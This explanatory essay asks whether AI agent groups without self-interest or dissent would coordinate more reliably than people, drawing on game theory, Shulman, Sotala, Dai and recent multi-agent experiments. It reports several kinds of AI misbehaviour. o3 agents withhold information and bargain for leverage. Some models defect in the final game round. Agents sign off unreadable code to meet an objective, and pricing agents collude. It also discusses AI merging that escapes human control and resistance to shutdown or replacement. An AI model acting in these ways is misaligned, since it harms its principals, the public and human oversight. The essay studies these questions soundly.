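# Would AI systems without self-interest or dissent be more reliable coordinators than people?

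## What does the claim say, and what would make a coordinator reliable?

Coordination means fitting several members' actions together to reach a joint result. Human groups lose effort because members pursue their own interests, form factions, argue over the plan and sometimes refuse to carry it out. Some writers argue that groups of AI agents could avoid these losses. An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web search or a file editor, over many steps to complete a task. Many agents can run from one model and under one instruction. If none of them has private aims or objects to the plan, these writers expect the group to coordinate more reliably than people would.

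Suppose a company wants a security review of a program that has ten parts. Ten reviewers, who could be people or AI agents, must divide the parts among themselves, examine one each, and combine their findings into a single report. AI agents form a *uniform group* if they all run the same model and a *mixed group* if they run different models. The company is the reviewers' *principal*, the term that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses for the actor on whose behalf an agent acts. If the company builds or tells every reviewer to pursue one goal, a sound report on the whole program, the group has a *shared objective*. "Coordinator" here means the whole group, which has to organise itself, and not only a member that assigns the work.

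### Conflicts of interest and coordination problems

The review can fail because a reviewer skimps on a dull part to save effort, or because two diligent reviewers both examine part four and nobody examines part seven. Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from miscoordination, in which agents fail despite having the same goal.

A *conflict of interest* exists when what is best for one member is not best for the group. Suppose two human reviewers, A and B, share the credit for the report. Careful work by either reviewer is worth 1.5 units to each of them, but takes 2 units of effort from the one who does it. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

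| | B works carefully | B skimps |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| **A works carefully** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A skimps** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B works carefully, A gets 1.5 by skimping and 1 by working. If B skimps, A gets 0 by skimping and −0.5 by working. A therefore gets 0.5 more by skimping in either case, and the same holds for B, so both skimp and get 0 when they could each have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to be the only one who defects, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the lone cooperator's payoff.

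In a *coordination problem*, members want the same outcome but must fit their actions together to reach it. For example, A and B must each pick a file format before they can merge their findings. Either format will do, but findings in different formats are useless to the company.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| **A uses format 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

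Neither reviewer can gain by letting the other down, but two outcomes are equally good and the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one. Choosing which side of the road to drive on has the same structure, and people settle it by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the American practice of driving on the right, a regularity that people choose rather than one fixed by nature.

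Dividing the ten parts among ten reviewers is also a coordination problem, but here the reviewers have to act differently from one another. They can take one part each in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, all equally good. If each picked a part at random without talking to the others, they would cover the whole program about once in 2,756 attempts. Reviewers who all reasoned identically would do worse, since they would all pick the same part. *Symmetry breaking* is the step by which identical agents come to take different roles or actions. Here, a list assigning each reviewer a different part would be enough.

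A shared objective removes the prisoner's dilemma but does not solve the format game. If A and B care only about the group's total, each of them values joint careful work in the prisoner's dilemma at 2, careful work by one reviewer at 1, and joint skimping at 0. Working carefully is then best whatever the other does. In the format game, every 1 becomes a 2 and every 0 stays the same, so the reviewers still have two equally good outcomes and no way to choose between them.

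This works only if "the same goal" is taken strictly. Hammond and colleagues distinguish identical preferences over outcomes from merely symmetric ones. Two agents on a team that wins or loses together have identical goals, while two agents who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric goals. Ten copies of a model, each told to write the highest-rated section of the report, have the same instructions but are competing. Hammond and colleagues add that people seldom share an objective in the strict sense, since even teammates who want to win the match may care who scores. Designers can more easily give several AI systems exactly the same goal.

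### Self-interest, faction and dissent

The claim treats several human failings as one kind, though they affect a group in different ways. *Self-interest* is a tendency to put one's own payoff, survival or standing ahead of the group's result. Reviewers act from self-interest when they skimp on their work, or when they hide a mistake to protect their reputation.

Removing self-interest does not by itself remove conflicts of interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prisoner's dilemma can arise whatever goals the players pursue. For example, one reviewer might care only about customers' privacy and another only about keeping the program running. Neither seeks personal gain, but each can still hold back effort from their joint report to spend it on the cause they care about.

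Removing self-interest also does not give agents a shared objective. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates this. Ten agents hold different pieces of information, and each needs pieces from the others to complete its own tasks. Agent *i*'s payoff, *Rᵢ*, is a fixed revenue for every task it submits. Sending a piece to another agent costs nothing and adds nothing to *Rᵢ*, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff would have no reason to help or to withhold. Removing its interest in *Rᵢ* would still not give it a reason to help. All ten are instructed to maximise the group's total, *W* = *R*₁ + … + *R*₁₀, and an agent that truly pursued *W* would send whatever the others asked for.

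A *faction* is a subgroup that pursues its own aims against those of the whole group. For example, three reviewers who want the company to drop an outside supplier might agree to review that supplier's code more harshly than it deserves, even if none of them would profit. They have to coordinate to do this, so skill at coordination can help a faction as well as it helps the whole group.

*Dissent* is open disagreement with the group, and it takes two forms. An *objection* concerns what is true, as when a reviewer points out that the plan leaves out the login page. A *refusal* concerns what should be done, as when a reviewer declines to examine the program because the company does not own it. Someone can object and still do the work as planned, or accept every factual statement in the plan and still refuse to take part. An objection gives the group information, which may be wrong and takes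 time to check. A refusal withholds an action, which delays the plan whether it is good or bad.

People do dissent for private reasons, such as to avoid tedious work or win a quarrel, but a reviewer with no private motive could also object because the login page is missing. Dissent therefore doesn't always belong with self-interest as a source of waste. Nor does a lack of dissent always mean that everyone agrees. If nine reviewers call a flaw harmless, the tenth, who had thought it serious, may change the verdict to match. This is *conformity*, moving towards the majority's answer because it is the majority's. From outside, the group looks exactly like ten reviewers who examined the flaw separately and agreed.

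### Three meanings of "reliable"

When people call a group reliable, they may mean that it usually finishes its task (*completion*). They may also mean that its failures are small and independent, so that one member's mistake doesn't come with many others like it (*contained failure*). Or they may mean that the group does what its principals or the public would approve of if they saw everything it did (*endorsement*).

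A group whose members err together can do better on completion but worse on contained failure. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of getting a part wrong. On average, one part in ten is wrong whether or not the reviewers err together. If they err independently, all ten parts are right about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and all ten are wrong once in ten billion reviews. If they always err together, all ten parts are right 90% of the time and all ten are wrong the other 10%. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that members make on the same cases more often than they would by chance, and always erring together is the extreme case.

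Suppose the company tells ten agents to have all ten parts signed off by Friday each week. All ten signatures arrive on time every week, so the group could hardly do better at completing its task. But all ten agents wrongly judge an outdated encryption routine to be safe, and every part contains it, so this one mistake leaves the whole program open to attack. The agents also sign two parts that arrived in a form they could not read, because their objective was to get every part signed. The company wanted a safe program and would not have endorsed these sign-offs.

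Carlini describes a milder version of the same gap in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, an account of a project in which sixteen agents wrote a large program on their own. He warns that with autonomous systems it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is.

Endorsement also depends on whose approval counts. Dafoe and colleagues separate "vertical" coordination, between a principal and the agent that serves it, from "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose preferences all matter. The ten reviewers have one principal. If ten companies each sent an agent, every agent could serve its own company faithfully and the group would still contain the companies' conflicts. The public may also reject what the principals like. Pricing agents that jointly keep prices high cooperate very well, but their cooperation harms the public,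 which is why Hammond and colleagues count collusion as a failure.

### How groups of AI agents work today

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as a large language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model reads a text and writes an action, such as a search query. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next action, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. A group consists of several such loops connected by some channel.

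In Anthropic's research system, the channel runs through a lead agent, which analyses the user's question, makes a plan and starts subagents that search in parallel. When they return their findings, the lead decides whether to start more, and at the end a separate agent attaches the citations. In the version Anthropic described, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead waited for each batch to finish. In the security review, a lead agent would break the symmetry by assigning part seven to one particular agent.

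Other designs let the members talk to each other. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its programming tool Claude Code, describes agent teams that also have a lead but add a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent, so that teammates can write to each other by name. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate can claim the next free one, and a file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at once. The design leaves some room for dissent, since a teammate can reject the lead's request to shut down and explain why, and a user can appoint one teammate as devil's advocate. Anthropic labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default.

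Carlini's sixteen agents had no leader and sent each other no messages. They worked on copies of a shared set of files. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to a common folder. If another agent tried to claim the same task, the software that synchronised the copies forced it to choose a different one. When an agent finished a task, it merged its changes with everyone else's and removed its claim.

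In all three designs, the members of a uniform group share weights but not context. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they hold its general knowledge and habits. Developers can copy them at little cost, so one expensive training run can supply millions of instances, as Hammond and colleagues note. The context is the text that one instance is working from: its instructions, what it has read and what it has done so far. Each instance has its own context window, which limits how much of that text it can hold. A new teammate in Claude Code loads the project's standing instructions and a starting message from the lead, but not the lead's conversation history. Carlini's agents began each session with no context and had to work out where the project stood from progress notes that earlier sessions had left in the files.

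The agent on part three therefore has the same training as the agent on part seven, but it doesn't have that agent's latest findings unless a message or file passes them on. Anthropic reports that its agents make different decisions from one run to the next even with identical prompts, so copies don't always act alike. A Claude Code user can also mix models in a group, because each teammate can run either the lead's model or another that the user names.

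The claim covers systems like these and also imagined successors, in which very large numbers of agents might run a whole firm or public agency with few people involved. Whether the agents in current groups lack self-interest, and how well they work together, are open factual questions. The claim about future groups is that if designers could build agents with one shared objective and no self-interest or dissent, those agents would coordinate more reliably than people. Results from current models bear on this conditional claim only partly, since later models may fail in other ways. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they allow that conflict and collusion could get worse as those abilities grow.

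## Why might agents without private motives coordinate better?

The argument is older than today's groups of AI agents. The people who first made it were writing about digital minds, meaning software that could do any intellectual work a person can. They reasoned that digital minds, unlike people, might be able to copy themselves, edit what they want or merge two sets of wishes into one, and that a group of such minds could then get rid of conflicts of interest that people have to live with.

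### Copies that share a goal

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers emulations, which are programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for their shared aims.

Self-sacrifice matters because much of the gain comes from copying and deleting workers. A person's output varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction, but an operator could save an emulation in its best state, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A worker who cared about its own survival would try to escape, while a member of a superorganism would accept being replaced.

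An operator could also use saved copies to check loyalty. Every copy starts with the motives of the version it came from, so the operator could put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software, and keep a version that passed. Copies might become less alike as their experiences differ, but Shulman suggests they would consent to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies. He concludes that any number of copies with the same stable motives could solve collective action problems, the many-person relatives of the prisoner's dilemma, without laws to force them. For example, a line of highly trained emulations earns most if it limits its own numbers, since unlimited copying would drive wages down to the cost of the hardware. A superorganism could do this voluntarily, while self-interested copies would need patents and courts to restrain them.

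Copying a person doesn't by itself produce agents with identical preferences. Two copies of someone who cares only about personal survival each want a different individual to survive, so their preferences are symmetric but not identical. Shulman's argument therefore needs originals with particular attitudes, such as people who would regard a close copy's survival as their own, or who would give up their lives for a cause, as soldiers do. He adds that even a self-centred original would have a reason to change its descendants. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, it serves A best for B and C to care equally about each other.

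*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) starts from a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. Public goods benefit everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide them. In a large group, one member's contribution makes almost no difference to whether the good is provided, so each member has an incentive to leave the work to others. Small groups have less of this problem, partly because they can enforce cooperation more easily.

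Sotala traces human self-interest to evolution, but he also thinks any agent with a goal has a reason for self-interest, because it can't pursue the goal if it no longer exists. That reason weakens when many copies share the goal, because losing one copy hardly threatens the goal. Designers might therefore build minds with no self-interest. Sotala writes that such minds could be identical, share one goal system and "co-operate perfectly with one another", with no losses from defection and no spending on enforcement. He also expects copies to misunderstand each other less, because they would attach the same meanings to the same words. Even selfish copies would have this second benefit, because it comes from their likeness.

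Sotala argues that human organisations become less efficient as they grow and are prone to capture by smaller interest groups inside them. A group whose members all had the same goal would contain no such interest groups. But he says perfect cooperation depends on how easily designers can understand and modify minds. If they can't do so reliably, they can't be sure they have removed self-interest. He also allows that emulations of people might cooperate no better than people do now.

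According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the third chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists unlimited duplication among the advantages of digital minds and treats well-aligned goals as one of its results. The guide adds that minds with a shared goal still have to communicate when they split a task, and that one equally capable but faster mind would have to do less of this.

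Shulman did not think good coordination alone would make such groups safe. He imagined two powers with weapons so destructive that a first strike would wipe out one side, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who value their own lives would see a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace its lost members and might treat the exchange as routine. Copies of one saved state could also staff an entire police force and bureaucracy, which could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny. In both cases, the group would carry out any task more dependably because no member would refuse.

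### Merging instead of trading

Copies of an AI start with the same goal, but Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, asks what two AIs with different goals could do. He begins with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they must bargain, enforce contracts and accept that some deals will fail because one side knows more than the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on continuing *agency costs*, the losses that arise when managers and employees don't act in the owners' interest.

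Two AIs would merge by building a third AI and handing it everything they own. Economists describe an agent's goals with a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers more. If the two AIs have utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, the new AI would maximise *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂, where the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, reflects the bargain they struck. In the security review, the reviewer devoted to privacy and the one devoted to keeping the program running could hand their work to one successor that valued both. Dai argues that the two AIs would need to verify the successor only once, during its construction, and that this seems much easier than proving what an existing AI is running. After that, there would be no agent with a separate aim left to supervise. He suggests that a whole society of AIs might merge into one in this way.

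Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. If AIs can merge, he argues, they won't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on being protected by such laws. He also argues that an AI that lets a person shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, so developers who kept their AIs under human control might put those AIs at a competitive disadvantage.

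Readers of that post raised several doubts. One was that advanced AIs may not have an explicit utility function to combine, because their preferences might be spread through a neural network and impossible to separate from everything else in it. Another was that software could find it easier than people do to break an agreement, because it can copy itself elsewhere and has no body for an authority to detain. The parties would also still have to bargain over how to split the gains, that is, over *w*, and an AI that showed another its code could choose what to show. Dai replied that two AIs without explicit utility functions could still jointly build a successor with compromise values, and that designers can search a far wider range of minds than evolution did, so they should find some that cooperate better than people. His reply makes better cooperation plausible eventually, but it gives no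 reason to think that a given system can already cooperate better than people.

Today's AI agents don't merge in this sense, so the objection about utility functions barely weakens the argument about copies. A developer can run ten instances of one model without knowing how the model represents its goals. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) makes this simpler argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Dai observes that large firms save money by spreading fixed costs, but that firms stop growing at some size because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. He imagines a firm in which every worker is an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. It would need no audits to catch self-serving employees, and no employee would put effort into impressing superiors. Dai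 argues that such firms could grow much larger, and he sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy.

Dai writes that the AGI firm would remove almost all internal coordination costs, and then explains that he means the costs caused by differences in values. The first claim follows only if differences in values cause nearly all of the coordination costs in human firms, which is a large assumption.

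The economist Robin Hanson had already questioned that assumption in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman. He accepts that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", because many other factors affect coordination. He also expects that keeping values shared would take a lot of resources, since members of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values can drift as they do, and the drift has to be found and corrected. Shulman's remedy of constantly replacing workers with fresh copies has a drawback too. Copies assigned to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learned in one mind. The single version that does best on average may be worse at every job than the copy that specialized in it.

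Hanson adds that property rights, contracts and trade would already deliver most of the gains Shulman describes. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. A society would need property rights anyway to stop unrelated emulations from robbing each other, and extending them to copies of the same emulation would take little extra effort. On this view, the proper comparison is between agents without self-interest and self-interested agents under good rules. Dai replied, in the discussion of his own post, that most real coordination costs seemed to him to come from differences in values. Evidence about human groups can help settle this factual disagreement.

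### What self-interest costs a team

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström analysed how self-interest reduces effort. In a simple version of his model, ten team members share their output equally. Member *i* chooses an effort *eᵢ*, which adds *eᵢ* to the team's output. That member's payoff is a tenth of the total output minus *eᵢ*²/2 for the effort. Nobody can tell how much anyone else contributed, so the team can't pay people according to their effort.

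A selfish member receives only a tenth of what their effort adds, so they maximise *e*/10 − *e*²/2 and choose *e* = 0.1. A member who values the total surplus (everyone's output minus everyone's costs) counts all of what their effort adds, so they maximise *e* − *e*²/2 and choose *e* = 1.

| | Ten selfish members | Ten members who value the total |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| **Effort of each** | 0.1 | 1 |
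| **Total output** | 1 | 10 |
| **Total cost of effort** | 0.05 | 5 |
| **Total surplus** | 0.95 | 5 |

The selfish team gets 19% of the surplus it could have had. Every member would be better off if all of them worked at 1, since each would then get 0.5 instead of 0.095. But a selfish member whose nine colleagues work at 1 gets 0.905 by working at 0.1, so selfish members would break an agreement to work at 1. They face the same temptation as in the prisoner's dilemma, but with ten players and a range of effort levels.

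The loss from self-interest grows with the size of the team. With *n* members, a selfish team produces a surplus of 1 − 1/(2*n*), while a team that values the total produces *n*/2. Two selfish members get 75% of the possible surplus, and a hundred get about 2%. This matches Olson's account of large groups and explains why writers who imagine millions of copies expect large gains from removing self-interest.

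Real teams can reduce the loss in other ways. If a supervisor could observe each member's effort, the team of ten could pay for effort directly, which would be worthwhile if supervision cost less than the 4.05 in lost surplus. Holmström also showed that an outsider could restore full effort without watching anyone. The outsider could pay each member 1 if total output reaches 10, and keep the output if it falls short. When nine members work at 1, the tenth nets 0.5 by also working at 1 and gets nothing by slacking. However, if nobody works, no single member can gain by starting, since producing 10 units alone would cost 50. The scheme therefore replaces the conflict of interest with a coordination problem, in which the members may all work or may all stay idle.

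People are also less selfish than the model's members. If each member gives a colleague's payoff half the weight of their own, they choose *e* = 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the surplus rises to about 3.99, which recovers three-quarters of the loss. Replacing a team of professionals who care about the result with selfless agents would therefore gain less than the comparison of 0.95 with 5 suggests.

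The model leaves out coordination problems. Team output is the sum of the members' efforts, so ten selfless reviewers would count as a perfect team even if they all examined part four.

### How much human failure has this cause?

Psychologists call the loss of effort in groups *social loafing*. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams's *Social Loafing* (1993) combined 78 studies that compared how hard people worked together and alone. On average, people's effort was 0.44 standard deviations lower in groups. If effort follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people working alone would put in more than the average group member. The effect shrank when someone could evaluate individual contributions and when the task meant something to the participants. The effect of evaluation fits Holmström's model, in which the problem arises because nobody can see individual effort. The size of the loss in experiments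 isn't a measure of how often loafing makes joint projects fail, since firms supervise their employees and people who loaf still get some of the work done.

Self-interest can also redirect effort without reducing it. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988), the economist Paul Milgrom modeled firms in which managers' decisions affect who gains, which gives employees a reason to spend working time persuading managers. In the security review, a reviewer might spend a day arguing for the part that will impress clients, and the company would lose that day's work even if she argued honestly. Milgrom showed that a firm may do better by limiting managers' discretion or refusing to listen to employees, although it then loses useful information. His theoretical model explains why firms tolerate rigid rules, but it doesn't measure how much work they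 lose to lobbying.

Conflicting interests can make even a simple matching task harder. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich had pairs of people try to pick the same option without talking. When both players earned the same amount from a match, an obvious label helped them match. In some games where their payoffs differed by as little as 2%, pairs matched less often than they would have by choosing at random. Agents who cared only about the joint total would have had no reason to react to the difference. Unlike Holmström's model, this result suggests that some apparent coordination failures come from self-interest.

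However, better motives wouldn't correct the errors that Chip Heath and Nancy Staudenmayer describe in *Coordination Neglect* (2000). They distinguish aligning people's goals from aligning their actions, and review research in which people failed at the second. People focus on dividing a task and give too little thought to recombining the pieces. They try to improve single components when the difficulty lies in how the components fit together. They also communicate too little, because it is hard to imagine not knowing what one knows, and specialists in different fields often need a translation that nobody provides.

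The essay *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* argues that coordination usually fails because people lack information. In one example, a car dealership's marketing staff advertise particular cars without telling the sales staff which ones. Another is the American invasion of Grenada in the 1980s, when the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an officer who needed to reach the other service had to find a pay phone. The essay attributes such failures to difficulty finding the right people, having no way to reach them, and differences in language. A dictator who could settle any dispute by decree wouldn't solve these problems, because the dictator wouldn't know who should be talking to whom either.

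The essay gives no sources for its examples and no count to support the word "usually". A commenter objected that poor information is almost always mixed with differing goals and distrust, and that these may be what stops people from sharing information. Grenada fits this objection well, because two services that compete for money and prestige have less reason to buy compatible radios. A shared objective years earlier might have prevented the problem. The essay's author replied that most such failures would disappear if the right two or three people spent a day in a room together, and that these people would usually be happy to talk.

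*Testing team reasoning* describes two studies of whether people coordinate better when they feel more like one unit, as they should, by a wide margin, if private motives are the main obstacle. The studies used games in which both players want to match and only the payoffs distinguish the options. *Team reasoning* means asking "what should we choose?" instead of "what should I choose?". It can help if, for example, two options pay each player 10 for a match and a third pays 9. Players who aim for 10 have to guess which of the two options the other will pick, so they match half the time and earn 5 on average. Players who ask what would work for the pair can both take the 9. In the online experiment, an attempt to strengthen the players' sense of being a group didn't have the expected effect. How close players felt to their partners had a correlation of only 0.18 with choices that fit team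 reasoning, so closeness accounts for about 3% of the variation in those choices (0.18 squared). Greater closeness was at best a small help to these players, whose interests were already aligned.

None of this work estimates the share of human coordination failures caused by private motives. Self-interest clearly wastes groups' time and effort, both directly and through the supervision, contracts and rigid rules used to control it. But the research on coordination neglect describes common failures among people who want the same result. Dai's claim that differences in values cause most of the trouble is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

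### The argument as three premises

The case for AI agents as more reliable coordinators needs three claims:

1. AI agents lack self-interest and the motives behind faction and obstructive dissent, or developers can build agents that lack them.
2. These motives cause most failures of joint work.
3. Removing them adds no new failures.

Shulman and Sotala describe how the first of these premises could come true for minds that don't yet exist, though competition between AI systems might favour the selfish ones. Dai states the second, and Hanson disputes it. The third gets the least attention, even though one member's objection can expose a mistake the rest of the group has missed.

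Agents without private motives can be more reliable than people even if the second and third premises are partly false. If human groups fail at 20 of 100 joint projects, and self-interest, faction and quarrels account for 12 of those failures, equally skilled agents without them would fail at 8. If the lack of dissent caused 5 new failures, the agents would fail at 13, still fewer than people. But if private motives accounted for only 4 of the original 20 failures, the same 5 new failures would bring the agents' total to 21, one more than people. This count treats every failure as equally bad, so it measures only completion, not contained failure or endorsement.

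## Do today's AI agents lack self-interest?

Shulman and Sotala imagined minds without self-interest. Researchers can now test whether existing AI agents lack it by giving them a group goal and seeing whether they pursue it, or by offering them a gain at the group's expense and seeing whether they take it.

These tests measure what agents do, not what they want. An agent that withholds information might be pursuing its own aim, but it might also have misread an unclear instruction or be imitating negotiators in its training text. The cause hardly matters for the group's output on a given day, but it does matter for predicting how the agent will behave elsewhere and for choosing a remedy.

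### Sharing that costs nothing

In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, ten agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and could share information without penalty. They started with 100 pieces of information split among them. Each agent always had two open tasks, each of which required four particular pieces and earned an imaginary $10,000. A public directory showed who held which piece, and agents kept a copy of anything they sent. The game lasted 20 rounds, and agents could request, send and submit as much as they liked on each turn.

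The best strategy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent can request pieces in one round and submit in the next, so it finishes two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, or ten two-round cycles, ten agents would finish 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this strategy averaged 204, which is the ceiling. It exceeded 200 because agents gradually collected pieces that later tasks also needed.

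The researchers tested eight models, always in groups where every agent ran the same model. They also ran two versions of the experiment to separate unwillingness from incompetence. In one, software requested every missing piece, so the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to request pieces and submit tasks. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

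| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 did well only when it no longer had to share. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests but was bad at making them. General ability was a poor predictor of performance, since o3 is more capable than o3-mini but completed a third as many tasks.

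The researchers also searched 8,807 of the private thoughts that agents wrote in each round for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's thoughts and 8% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept its own copy after sending. The researchers acknowledge that written thoughts can be rationalisations, but o3's fit its behaviour.

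The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. When its agents made their own requests, they answered 95% of those they received, and only 0.1% of their thoughts mentioned deliberate withholding. Yet the group's output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests for them. The extra requests may have overwhelmed the agents, so a low score in this version doesn't always mean they refused to share. Even o3's agents had a problem other than withholding, as they submitted fewer than half of the tasks for which they already held every piece.

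A bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. Self-interest may explain the increase, but the bonus also added to the group's revenue and signalled that the designers wanted sharing. Spelling out the best strategy, without any payment, raised o3's output to 63 tasks. It raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to 157, compared with 137 with the bonus.

Since withholding had earned o3's agents nothing, they seem to have bargained out of habit. The group lost five-sixths of its possible output, even though its members had the same weights and instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents rarely had this problem, so it isn't a general feature of AI agents. All eight models date from 2025, and the tests of newer ones mostly use games in which agents give something up by cooperating.

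### Games with a real conflict of interest

In a public-goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a shared pool that benefits everyone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each in every round. They multiplied the tokens in the pool by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. If all seven agents use the same pool, each token an agent contributes returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to that agent, so it gains by keeping the token. But if they all contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. The agents could also choose a pool whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The prompt explained the rules without giving the agents a goal, so the results show how the models behaved by default.

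People who played an earlier version of this game contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's early *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer, contributed less, with 9.2 tokens from o1-preview and 5.4 from o1-mini. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may harm it. However, another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when they set it to reason for longer, averaging 9.3 tokens at its low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Differences in training could therefore explain the gap between models better than reasoning does.

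In shared-resource games, players take from a common stock and lose it if they take too much. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that in GovSim, a 2024 simulation of this kind, smaller models kept using up the stock despite good intentions. The stock lasted longer when the agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including several from 2026, in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 56%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once, but most of the models' games lasted ten rounds, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate early.

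The last round is more revealing, because nobody can punish a player who defects in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, which is consistent with cooperating only when it benefits from doing so. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people. It may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may just fail to apply the reasoning that favours defection. Affonso says the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

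Cooperation also changed between generations of models. It fell from 50% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash line. A company that tested its agents for cooperation would have to test them again after every upgrade.

Other recent results depend just as much on the model and the setting. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models cooperated more than people in both conditions, and one, Qwen, always cooperated. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model was shown. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it was shown one past round and 25% when it was shown eighty. Three other models cooperated almost every time, however many rounds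 they were shown. A short test might therefore miss this kind of decline in agents that work together for weeks.

A stated goal can override whatever tendency a model has. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told every agent to maximise its own points in four games, each played only once. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected, even though other Claude and Gemini models had cooperated most of the time in Affonso's games. The two experiments differ in both their instructions and the number of rounds, so comparing them doesn't show how much the instruction alone mattered. But since the agents in *CoopEval* were told to play selfishly, they may have defected without any selfish motive of their own.

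*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that models vary widely in economic games and that extra information in the prompt easily sways them. The first premise is therefore false as a general statement about today's agents. Some models do put the group first more often than people do, which supports the weaker claim that developers can build agents with less self-interest than people. But developers can't yet count on that behaviour lasting when the model, the prompt or the length of the job changes.

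### Shutdown and replacement

Another form of self-interest is resistance to being replaced, which would undermine Shulman's superorganism.

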